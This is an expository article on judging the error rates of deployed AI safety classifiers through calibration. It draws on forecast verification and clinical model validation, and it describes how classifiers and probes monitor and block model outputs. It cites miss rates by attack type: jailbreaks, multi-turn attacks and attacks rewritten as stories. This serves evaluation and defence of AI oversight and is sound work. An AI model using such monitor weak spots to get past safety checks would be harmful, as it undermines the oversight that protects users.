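# Using calibration to support error-rate claims about deployed AI safety classifiers

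## What safety classifiers report and which error rates matter

A safety classifier is a model that scores, from 0 to 1, how likely an exchange is to be harmful. An exchange is one user request and the AI system's response. Developers run classifiers alongside the main model because training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not always work. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system flags every exchange that scores at or above it.

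Some harmful exchanges score below the threshold and some harmless ones score above it. To measure how often each happens in real traffic, people or a stronger model must read and label exchanges. Harmful exchanges are rare, so most of that labour goes into reading harmless ones. Calibration, the agreement between scores and observed frequencies, could remove the need for much of it. If one in five of the exchanges scored 0.2 is harmful, and every other score also matches its frequency, then the scores alone are enough to calculate the expected number of harmful exchanges on each side of the threshold.

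### From a score to an action

Developers attach different actions to a classifier's flag. OpenAI's system card for its GPT-5.6 models (2026), which documents their testing and safeguards, describes a system that can block responses. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If so, the conversation goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to sort responses into threat categories, and the system blocks those in the high-risk categories. For higher-risk uses, another classifier reads the main model's internal activations as the model generates a response, and can pause the output while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. OpenAI kept this design for GPT-6 Astra.

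Anthropic instead sends requests that trigger its biology classifier to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, which answers the user (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Human review is another option. OpenAI may escalate accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to manual review. OpenAI's guide for companies that build on its separate moderation models advises them to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, "not as an automatic blocking decision".

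Many deployed systems use a small classifier to select which exchanges a larger one will check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version. A linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's activations, scores every exchange. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the final score for an escalated exchange combines both outputs. The other 94.5% of exchanges receive only the probe's score and may well include most of the misses. The probe also produces a running score while the response is being written, and one crossing of the threshold is enough to flag the exchange. An analyst studying these scores must first choose which number to use as the exchange's score, such as the highest one reached.

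The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and misses. In *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), a study of a detector for unsafe requests to vision-language models, raising the threshold reduced refusals of safe requests but let more unsafe ones through. Choosing a threshold therefore requires a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, and some developers state that judgement explicitly. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors on validation data. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed cyberattack request, and a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question less than half as heavily as a miss. They reasoned that attacks are very rare in real use, so a classifier that often fires on ordinary prompts would be intolerable.

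### Six rates from one table

Every exchange is either harmful or harmless, and the system either flags it or does not. An invented example with a million exchanges fills the four cells:

| Classifier A | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 997,800 | 998,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The table below gives six rates calculated from these counts. The last column gives the same rates for a second invented classifier, B, which also flags 2,000 of the million exchanges but catches only 100 of the 1,000 harmful ones.

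| Rate | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | flagged ÷ all exchanges | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Prevalence | harmful ÷ all exchanges | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Miss rate | unflagged harmful ÷ all harmful | 20% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | flagged harmless ÷ all harmless | 0.12% | 0.19% |
| Precision | flagged harmful ÷ all flagged | 40% | 5% |
| Harm rate among unflagged exchanges | unflagged harmful ÷ all unflagged | 0.02% | 0.09% |

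The miss rate is also called the false-negative rate, and 1 minus the miss rate is recall. Statisticians call the harm rate among unflagged exchanges the false omission rate.

For a claim about safety, the miss rate (or false-negative rate) usually matters most, because it is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier failed to flag. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges it flagged, which reflects the burden on other users. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for such classifiers, notes that a high false-positive rate means much safe content is blocked, while a high false-negative rate means unsafe content reaches users. Precision matters to whoever reviews the flags, because at 5% precision a reviewer reads nineteen harmless exchanges for each harmful one.

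The harm rate among unflagged exchanges can mislead because harm is rare. For both A and B, a developer could truthfully say that more than 99.9% of the exchanges that passed the classifier were harmless. A classifier that flagged nothing would score 99.9% on the same measure.

Of the six, only the flag rate can be read straight from a system's logs. Precision takes labels for the flagged exchanges, a manageable 2,000 here. The miss rate takes knowledge of the unflagged ones, and a reviewer who drew 5,000 of classifier A's unflagged exchanges at random would expect to find a single harmful one. This makes it tempting to let the flag rate do work that it cannot do. A and B have identical flag rates, and one misses 20% of harmful exchanges while the other misses 90%. The identity behind this is

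flag rate = prevalence × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate.

If only the flag rate is known, almost any miss rate is possible. The flag rate does limit the false positive rate, because a system that flags 0.2% of exchanges cannot flag much more than 0.2% of the harmless ones. If the prevalence of harm is also known, the flag rate sets a minimum miss rate. A system that flags 0.05% of traffic when 0.1% is harmful must miss at least half the harmful traffic, even if every flag is correct.

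Anthropic reported, for example, that the August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. This is a change in the flag rate, which the company attributes to fewer false positives. Anthropic also wrote that it had verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. This second claim concerns the miss rate, but Anthropic gave no number for it.

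Precision changes with prevalence even when the classifier stays the same. Classifier A has a precision of 40% where one exchange in a thousand is harmful. If prevalence rises to 1% while its miss rate and false-positive rate stay fixed, its precision rises to about 87%. A precision figure from a test set that is half harmful is therefore a poor guide to precision in deployment. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and the mixed speech called Surzhyk, addresses this by computing precision at assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%.

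Some test sets contain no safe text, so they cannot be used to measure a false-positive rate. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a Polish safety classifier, describes a benchmark of 520 texts, all unsafe. With settings fitted to that benchmark, safe text scored about 0.30 against a threshold of 0.025, so the classifier flagged every input. Testing on the benchmark could not have revealed this problem.

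### Calibrated scores

A classifier's scores are calibrated if, among all exchanges scored *s*, a share *s* is harmful. In symbols, P(harmful | score = *s*) = *s* for every score that occurs. The clinical literature applies the same idea to patients. According to *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*, 30% of the patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 30% risk go on to have the event. Calibration is always relative to a population, so scores that are calibrated in one population may not be in another.

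Machine-learning papers often use a slightly different definition. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's confidence in its chosen label with the share of those labels that were correct. An exchange with a harm score of 0.1 then counts as a "safe" verdict with confidence 0.9 and is grouped with exchanges that have a harm score of 0.9. Errors can cancel within such a group. Suppose it holds equal numbers of both, and 80% of the exchanges scored 0.9 are harmful but none of those scored 0.1 are. The verdicts are right 90% of the time, which matches the confidence, yet both scores are ten percentage points too high. The definition by harm score is the right one for estimating misses, because misses are among the exchanges with low scores.

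Calibration is separate from the ability to rank harmful exchanges above harmless ones, which clinical researchers call discrimination. *Developing clinical prediction models* treats the two as distinct dimensions of performance and recommends assessing both. *A clinician’s guide for developing a prediction model* gives an example in which a model predicts a 7% risk for a high-risk patient and 1% for a low-risk patient, but the observed risks are 70% and 10%. The model ranks the patients correctly, but both predictions are too low by a factor of ten.

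Conversely, a classifier that gave every exchange in the example above a score of 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated, because one in a thousand is harmful, but useless for deciding what to block. Ranking measures cannot detect miscalibration either. Squaring every score and the threshold changes neither which exchanges the system flags nor any ranking measure, but it turns a score of 0.5 into 0.25. If the scores were calibrated before, they no longer are.

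Safety classifiers show this gap in practice. Liu and colleagues tested WildGuard, an openly available classifier, on prompts designed to get around safeguards. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 92.8%, but its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and observed accuracy, was 34.9%. WildGuard sorted the prompts in that test set very well, but its confidence values would have been a poor basis for estimating errors. Calibration can be improved without retraining. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) notes that a classifier with good ranking curves may still need calibration, and names two methods, isotonic regression and Platt scaling, that fit a curve from raw scores to observed frequencies.

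### Calibrated thresholds

Papers on safety classifiers often use "calibrated" in a different sense. Cunningham and colleagues write that they calibrated their thresholds to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot. In effect, they ran the classifier over the collection and moved the threshold until the system flagged one exchange in a thousand. This procedure needs no labels and works with scores on any scale, even scores unrelated to the frequency of harm.

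Setting classifiers to the same flag rate allows a fair comparison of how many attacks they stop. Cunningham and colleagues made that comparison on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to break the safeguards. But the threshold fixes the flag rate only on WildChat, and the exchange classifier set this way went on to refuse 0.038% of production traffic. Setting the threshold this way also gives no reason to think that an exchange scored 0.3 has a 30% chance of being harmful.

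Other sources also use "calibration" in this looser sense. OpenAI warns that policies built on its moderation scores "may need recalibration" as it upgrades the underlying model, which in practice means choosing new thresholds. *Baszta* re-fits its thresholds, along with a factor that stretches or compresses the scores, on a labelled "calibration source" to reach a usable balance of errors. Because error rates can be inferred from scores only if the scores are calibrated, readers of a safety document should check whether the word describes the scores or the threshold.

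### What a complete claim names

A complete error-rate claim might read: "In September, on this product, the classifier failed to flag 20% (95% interval 14% to 27%) of the exchanges that trained reviewers applying our policy would judge harmful." This claim specifies the error, the target population, the period, the reference label and the uncertainty. If any of these is missing, the number can mean very different things.

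An error-rate claim needs to specify the unit being counted. Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that its safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions. A session can hold many exchanges, so the rate per exchange may be far lower. In OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6, recall on its biology test set was 87.7% for prompts, 89.7% for generated text and 94.8% overall, so the miss rate for the same system and data ranges from about 5% to 12% depending on the unit.

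The target population is the set of exchanges that a claim covers, and it can matter more than the choice of classifier. Kramár and colleagues tested their selected probe at a single threshold on several kinds of attack. It missed 2.4% of prompts built with known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards), 8.6% of short plain attack requests, 26% of attacks spread over several turns, and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The miss rate in deployment depends on the mix of attacks that users send, and a test set assembled by researchers does not measure that mix. OpenAI's recall figures have the same limit, since the company built its test set from difficult cases, some of them synthetic.

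The period over which an error rate is measured matters because both the traffic and the classifier change. Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it within weeks, so an error rate measured before the update describes the old version.

The reference label is the judgement, made by a person or a stronger model, that is treated as the truth about an exchange. It depends on policy as much as on facts. Anthropic deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign, and counts them as false positives. It also blocks dual-use virology and toxicology questions, many of them from legitimate researchers, but counts these as correct flags because they are in scope for the classifier. A critic who agreed on all the facts but labelled the same exchanges by the user's intent would calculate a much higher false-positive rate.

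*SITO* is a good model for reporting uncertainty. It gives 95% Wilson intervals, which stay reliable in small samples, for recall and the false-positive rate. It then computes a pessimistic estimate of precision from the lower bound on recall and the upper bound on the false-positive rate.

Evaluators usually estimate the error rate in such a claim by labelling a sample of the target population. The alternative, already used in other fields, is to estimate it from the model's scores. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) uses calibrated confidence to estimate the accuracy, sensitivity and precision of medical-image models without labels for the new images. It finds that existing methods err most on the rarer classes, which is a concern for safety classifiers when harmful content is rare. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar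 Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) notes that a detector's overconfidence makes its error rate look too low. It also notes that unlabelled data and a detector's outputs are generally not enough to determine true performance without further knowledge of the new data. When can scores replace labelled outcomes as evidence for a claim about misses and false alarms, and what must be known about the traffic first?

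## How forecasters test calibration

A tester checks a weather forecaster's calibration by collecting every day on which the forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain and seeing how close the share of rainy days is to 30%. The tester then does the same for every other probability the forecaster stated. A few hundred forecasts of 30% can show that the figure was wrong, whereas one dry day can't, because a 30% forecast allows for dry days. The method suited weather forecasters because they used only a few values, such as multiples of 10%, and soon saw the outcome.

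Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, sorted 85 US Weather Bureau rain forecasts into five probability bands. It rained more often in the higher bands, so the forecasts were informative, but it rained only about half the time in the top band (80% to 100%). Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. Later work by Murphy and Winkler, cited by Dawid (1982) in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, found that experienced forecasters were well calibrated on the whole.

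### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots these comparisons, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. Each group of forecasts is one point. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that the forecasts in that group were too high, and a point above it means that they were too low. If the low forecasts were too low and the high ones too high, the points form a line flatter than the diagonal, and the forecaster is overconfident. (Clinical researchers measure this pattern with a calibration slope and intercept.)

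A classifier can output any number between 0 and 1, so the tester first has to sort the scores into bins. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes how psychologists do this. They use ten bins of equal width and plot the frequency of events in each bin against the bin's midpoint. Midpoints work badly when events are rare. If nearly all the scores between 0 and 0.1 are close to 0.001, a perfectly calibrated classifier has an observed frequency of about 0.001 plotted against a midpoint of 0.05, so its scores look far too high. Plotting the frequency against the average score in the bin solves this.

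The number of bins also affects what a diagram shows. Tygert (2021), in *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population*, simulated a group of 5,000 people whose outcomes differed from the wider population's in a narrow notch around a score of 0.25. Diagrams with ten bins blurred the notch. A diagram with fifty bins of equal size showed it, but the points varied so much that it was hard to tell real variation from noise. A useful diagram therefore also gives the number of cases each point represents.

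### The Brier score and its three parts

Brier also wanted a single number for the quality of a set of forecasts, and one that a forecaster could not improve by saying something he did not believe. The Brier score, in its modern form, is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect. (Brier's own version counted rain and no rain separately, so it comes out twice as large.) A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70% expects a score of 0.21 if he says so, and 0.30 if he exaggerates to 100%.

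Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

To calculate reliability and resolution, forecasters group the forecasts by stated value. Reliability is the average squared distance between each group's forecast and its observed frequency, weighted by group size. It measures miscalibration, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's observed frequency and the base rate (the frequency over all cases). It is high when the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is base rate × (1 − base rate), so it depends only on the events.

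Suppose a forecaster makes 100 forecasts, and 50 of the events happen:

| Forecast | Cases | Events | Observed frequency | Gap from forecast | Gap from base rate (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

- Reliability = 0.5 × 0² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02
- Resolution = 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.09
- Uncertainty = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The Brier score is 0.02 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.18.

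The forecaster could have scored 0.16 by saying 0.8 wherever he said 0.6, which would have removed the reliability term without changing how he sorted the cases. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can always repair reliability, at least in principle, but cannot improve resolution. The correction looks better on past forecasts than it will on new ones, because the same outcomes are used to make it and to test it. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that the decomposition, when calculated from a sample, makes the score that recalibration could reach look better than it is. Siegert explains in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the three terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score when a bin holds different forecast values, which is a small complication for classifiers.

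A forecaster who said 0.5 every time in this example would be perfectly calibrated, with a reliability term of 0. But his resolution would also be 0, and his Brier score would be 0.25, worse than that of the miscalibrated forecaster above. His forecasts would not distinguish one case from another, and neither do the scores of the classifier that gives every exchange 0.001. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a similar example in which the weather alternates between rain and sun. A forecaster who gives a 100% chance of rain on rainy days and 0% on sunny days has a Brier score of 0, while one who says 50% every day has a score of 0.25, though both are calibrated.

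The Brier score can mislead when events are rare. If one exchange in a thousand is harmful, a classifier that scores everything 0.001 has a Brier score of about 0.001, which looks excellent. But that entire score comes from the uncertainty term, which depends only on how often harmful exchanges occur. A classifier's Brier score is therefore informative only when compared with the score of that constant forecast.

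### What a good calibration record proves

Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster, one whose forecasts obey the laws of probability, must be certain that he will be calibrated in the long run if he learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast. He must also be certain that he will be calibrated on any infinite selection of days, as long as the choice of each day does not depend on its outcome.

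Dawid took this as a problem for the theory, because real forecasters are often miscalibrated, yet a coherent forecaster has ruled that out in advance, however bad his record becomes. Joseph Kadane replied, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, that coherence is only a mild demand for internal consistency. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day, for example, is coherent. Both agree that consistent probabilities can be badly wrong about the world, so evidence that a classifier's scores are calibrated has to come from labelled outcomes, not from the scores themselves. Dawid thought people already treat statistical systems sensibly in this respect, because they use a diagnostic program only while it seems to work and change or discard it when its predictions clearly fail.

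Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a good calibration record proves little about what the forecaster knows. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of days, even one chosen by an opponent, if he picks his forecasts partly at random. Without randomness he can fail, because an opponent who knows his rule can make it rain on exactly the days when the forecast is below 50%, so that every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. Oakes (1985) had already constructed a process of this general kind to defeat any given nonrandom rule.

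Foster and Vohra (2011) give a proof in *Calibration* that treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who controls the weather. If the opponent had to announce a strategy first, the forecaster could calculate each day's chance of rain, round it, and be calibrated. By the minimax theorem, announcing first is no disadvantage in a game of this type when randomness is allowed, so the forecaster must have a strategy that works without the announcement. Foster and Vohra also report a broader result by Sandroni, which covers any test that ends after a fixed number of forecasts. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would very probably pass such a test, an ignorant forecaster can pass it with the same probability.

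Foster and Hart therefore recommend judging expertise by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone. An error-rate claim requires less than expertise, since it needs only scores that match frequencies in the target population. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about relying on past calibration. The ignorant forecaster succeeds by adjusting his forecasts as he sees outcomes, but a deployed safety classifier gets no label after most exchanges. His forecasts also match only the days already seen, which doesn't guarantee that they will match later ones. Scores fitted to last month's labels could likewise fail to match later frequencies.

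Forecasters can adjust to outcomes without losing skill. Foster and Hart prove that if a forecaster replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same forecast, the Brier score falls in the long run by at least the amount due to miscalibration, whatever the weather.

### Expected calibration error and small samples

Machine-learning researchers usually reduce a reliability diagram to its expected calibration error (ECE):

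ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |average score in bin k − observed frequency in bin k|,

where nₖ is the number of cases in bin k. The ECE of the forecaster in the table is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, or ten percentage points. Liu and colleagues' figure for WildGuard was an ECE computed on the model's confidence in its verdicts.

ECE from a small sample is usually too high for a well-calibrated forecaster. Suppose a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, each bin holds 100 cases, and the true probabilities are all near 0.5. The observed frequency in a bin will still differ from 0.5 by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05. The average absolute gap is about 0.8 times that, or 0.04. Since ECE takes absolute values, gaps in opposite directions do not cancel. The forecaster therefore shows an ECE of about 4%, and adding more bins of 100 cases does not lower it. With 10,000 cases per bin,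 the ECE falls to about 0.4%.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated ECE for a perfectly calibrated image classifier, using 200 cases and 15 bins. Over a million runs, ECE was systematically large. They found the bias most severe for perfectly calibrated models, which makes well-calibrated classifiers look worse than they are and harder to distinguish from poorly calibrated ones. The bias also led to poor choices among three recalibration methods. Across ten image models, ECE selected the same method as their best estimate for only three models, while a less biased measure did so for seven.

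Binning can also hide errors, because forecasts that are too high and too low cancel out within a bin. With a very large sample, gaps due to chance vanish but this cancellation remains, so binned ECE understates the true error. Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of cases, which gave less bias than bins of equal width.

A direct remedy is to estimate the bias and subtract it. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) does this by treating the observed frequency in each bin as a draw from a normal distribution, and its estimate is much closer to the true calibration error when there are many bins or few cases. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that the corrected estimate can be slightly negative, but still prefers it for testing because tests based on the uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often. *T-Cal*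 (2022) constructs a case in which a related uncorrected statistic is lower on average for a miscalibrated model than for a calibrated one.

A tester can also measure the ECE's bias on a particular sample by simulation. The tester keeps the real scores, simulates an outcome for each using the score as its probability, and calculates the ECE. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of ECEs that a perfectly calibrated classifier would produce on that sample. If the real ECE falls inside this range, it is not evidence of miscalibration, but with few cases the range may be wide enough to hide a serious problem.

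For safety classifiers, ECE has a further weakness that no correction removes. It can look negligible even when the scores imply a miss rate that is far off. Classifier A in the earlier example left 998,000 exchanges unflagged, 200 of them harmful. If its scores for those exchanges added up to only 100, they would understate the misses by half, but this would add only about 0.01 percentage points to the ECE.

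### Measures that avoid bins or need fewer cases

Tygert compares a subpopulation with a full population without using bins, by sorting the cases by score and plotting a running total of the differences. The line is level where there is no deviation and steep over a range of scores with a consistent error. The height the line reaches gives a summary number. The same plot can compare outcomes with scores.

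In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) fit a correction to the scores on part of the data, then measure how much it helps on the rest. If the scores were already calibrated, no correction can help on average. The resulting estimate is, on average, no higher than the true calibration error. In a benchmark where they knew the true error, it was among the most accurate of 17 methods for yes-or-no outcomes. They also prove that no unbiased estimator exists, even in a very simple setting. A high estimate is good evidence that a classifier is miscalibrated, but a low one is weaker evidence that it is calibrated, because the fitted correction may have missed the problem.

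Someone making a safety claim needs an upper limit on the error, and ECE is hardest to use for this purpose. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, argue that a measure should be testable, meaning that a finite sample gives a reliable estimate of it, and actionable, meaning that a low value guarantees good decisions. ECE is actionable, but it is not testable in general when scores vary continuously. However, *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) constructs confidence intervals for ECE that are valid for large samples.

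An alternative measure, distance from calibration, is how far the scores are from the nearest perfectly calibrated set. It is testable, but Rossellini and colleagues show how it can fail. Suppose an event happens in 75% of cases, and a forecaster who always said 0.75 now says very slightly less when the event will happen and very slightly more when it won't. The forecasts are still almost identical to a calibrated set, so the distance is tiny. But flagging every score above 0.75 would now flag all the cases without the event and none of the cases with it.

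Rossellini and colleagues propose cutoff calibration error, which is both testable and useful for decisions that depend on a threshold. It is the largest difference, over all ranges of scores, between the number of events expected from the scores and the number that happen, divided by the total number of cases. This is close to what an error-rate claim needs, because one of those ranges is everything below the threshold. If the cutoff calibration error is 0.0001, the estimated number of misses in a million exchanges is wrong by at most 100. Rossellini and colleagues also show that isotonic regression controls this error, while Platt scaling can fail to do so even with unlimited data.

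Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, object that the guarantee covers only decision rules that move in one direction with the score. They want one that covers every way of using a score, and prove that no measure can provide it if people act on the exact scores. When every score in a sample is different, each has a single outcome, so in hindsight the best forecast always looks like 0 or 1. They therefore have users round the scores before acting. Binned ECE then works, but its sampling error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so cutting that error to a tenth takes a thousand times as many cases. Cutoff calibration error needs only a hundred times as many. Bairaktari and colleagues offer a new measure that keeps the broad guarantee with a nearly optimal error rate, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*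 (2026) proposes another and shows that it is testable and actionable. For a system that compares a score with one fixed threshold, the objection matters little, and the simpler cutoff measure seems the better fit.

### The choice of groups

All these measures compare averages over groups, and a different grouping can reverse the verdict. Suppose that a forecaster says 30% on 1,000 days in each of two regions:

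| Region | Days forecast at 30% | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| South | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Both | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |

The forecasts have an ECE of 0 when the regions are pooled, even though they are off by 20 percentage points in each region. The pooled result also depends on the share of days from each region. If 80% of the days came from the South, it would rain on 42% of all days. The same could happen with a safety classifier whose scores are too high in one language and too low in another.

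*On the Richness of Calibration* (Höltgen and Williamson, 2023) describes grouping by forecast alone as partly a historical accident. People evaluating weather forecasts had the predictions and the outcomes, but not the information behind the predictions. Testers of a classifier usually have the inputs, so they can also group by language, product or topic. They should still separate high scores from low ones within each group. Höltgen and Williamson describe a predictor that outputs 0 whenever the event happens and 1 whenever it does not. If the event happens in half the cases in each group, the average prediction matches the event's frequency in every group, even though every prediction is wrong.

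A forecast can pass a calibration test on several groupings of days and still fail on another. Foster and Vohra give the example of weather that repeats two dry days and two wet ones, with a constant forecast of a 50% chance of rain. The forecast matches the frequency of rain over all days, over odd days and over even days, but it always rains after two dry days in a row. Dawid's condition on selecting days is a sensible rule here too. The tester should choose the groups without looking at the outcomes, since anyone who has seen them can pick a group that makes the forecast pass or fail.

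Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires calibration in every one of a large collection of overlapping groups. Jessica Hullman, writing on a statistics blog, doubts that it can be achieved in many practical settings, because it requires so much data. She notes that some medical researchers consider calibration for every combination of patient characteristics utopian. Each split also brings back the small-sample problem. Dividing a bin of 100 cases into four groups of 25 doubles the gap that a perfect forecaster shows by chance, from about 4% to about 8%.

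## How clinical researchers test calibration in new populations

Hospitals often use a risk model on patients who differ from those its developers studied, so clinical researchers test models by external validation. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) defines this as evaluating a model on data that played no part in its development. Researchers use the model as published to calculate each new patient's risk, then compare the calculated risks with what happened. The new patients should represent the people on whom doctors will use the model. Testing a model meant for all adults on data from UK Biobank, a large research database, would leave doubts because the database covers only people aged 40 to 69.

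Because calibration is relative to a population, a model can pass this test in one place or period and fail in another. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers tracked its performance across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, its average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, while mortality had fallen to 2.8%. Its ability to rank patients by risk showed no systematic decline, so checking only the ranking would not have revealed that calibration had worsened.

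Many researchers have tested only how well a model ranks patients. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) cites a review of 78 external validation studies published in 2010. Most of the studies reported ranking performance, but 68% did not report evaluating calibration.

### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, distinguish four levels of calibration. A model that meets one level also meets those above it in this table:

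| Level | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the overall event rate | Observed-to-expected ratio, or calibration intercept |
| Weak | Predictions are not too high or too low on average, and not too extreme or too moderate | Calibration intercept and slope |
| Moderate | Of the patients given a risk *s*, a share *s* has the event | Smoothed calibration curve |
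| Strong | The predicted risk equals the event rate for every combination of predictor values | Event rate for each combination |

Moderate calibration is the ordinary meaning of the word.

The observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) is the number of events divided by the sum of the predicted risks. If a classifier's scores for a month add up to 1,000 and 1,500 exchanges are harmful, the ratio is 1.5 and the scores are too low on average. Some papers report the inverse, E:O, where a ratio of 1.5 means the scores are too high on average.

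An observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio near 1 is weak evidence of good calibration by itself. Riley, Archer and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether heart attack patients will die within 30 days. The model was built on data from 2,188 patients and tested on 38,642 others. The O:E ratio was 1.01, but the calibration curve showed that the model was accurate only for risks up to about 15%, and that its predictions above 20% were too high.

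The tester draws a smoothed curve by fitting a flexible line through all the individual outcomes instead of sorting patients into bins. Riley, Archer and colleagues insist on a smoothed curve partly because binned points stop at the average prediction in the highest bin. In the heart attack example, binned points alone would not have shown the extent of the error at high risks. But the curve is unstable in small samples, so Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues suggest leaving it out when data are scarce and reporting only the intercept and slope, which need fewer events.

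### The recalibration equation

The intercept and slope come from a logistic regression of the new patients' outcomes on their predicted risks:

logit(observed risk) = α + ζ × logit(predicted risk),

where logit(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. With α = 0 and ζ = 1, the fitted curve is the diagonal.

The slope ζ describes the spread of the predictions. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high predicted risks too high and low ones too low. With α = 0 and a slope of 0.5, for example, a predicted risk of 99% corresponds to an actual risk of 91%, and a predicted 1% to an actual 9%. The usual cause is overfitting, in which a model has learned chance features of its development data. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too moderate.

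For a safety classifier, calibration errors at low scores would most distort an estimate of how many harmful exchanges it misses. With the same α and slope, about 3% of the exchanges scored 0.001 would be harmful, thirty times the predicted 0.1%.

To measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall, the analyst fixes the slope at 1 and estimates only the intercept. The guide to CalibrationCurves, a statistical package hosted on CRAN, gives both versions of the equation. A negative intercept means the predicted risks are too high on average, and a positive one means they are too low. With an intercept of −1, a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to an actual risk of about 27%.

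These two numbers show the direction of an error, which expected calibration error (ECE) does not. *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour* reports all three for models tested on hospital patients with schizophrenia. One model had an ECE of 9.9% and a slope of 0.65, while another had an ECE of 11.8% and a slope of 2.69. The slopes show that the first model's predictions were too extreme and the second's too moderate, even though their ECEs were similar.

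The intercept and slope can have ideal values even when the calibration curve departs from the diagonal. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients whose risk depended on the logarithm of a blood marker, then fitted a model that used the marker's raw value. On the data used for fitting, the intercept was exactly 0 and the slope exactly 1, but the smoothed curve departed from the diagonal. Standard logistic regression always produces these values on its own development data, so they are informative only on new data.

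### Why strong calibration is utopian

A moderately calibrated model can still give wrong risk estimates for recognisable groups of patients. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues showed this with 10 million simulated patients and a model that gave too much weight to two predictors and too little to two others. The model's calibration curve lay on the diagonal, but the event rates for individual combinations of predictors fell on both sides of it.

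They call strong calibration utopian because it requires the true model. The model's equation would need the right form, although the real process may not follow any such equation. Its weights would have to be exact, but weights estimated from limited data tend to give predictions that are too extreme. It would have to include every nonlinear effect and every interaction between predictors. Measurement errors in the predictors also differ between settings, which undermines the idea that a single true model exists. Pursuing strong calibration can do harm because it encourages complex models that overfit.

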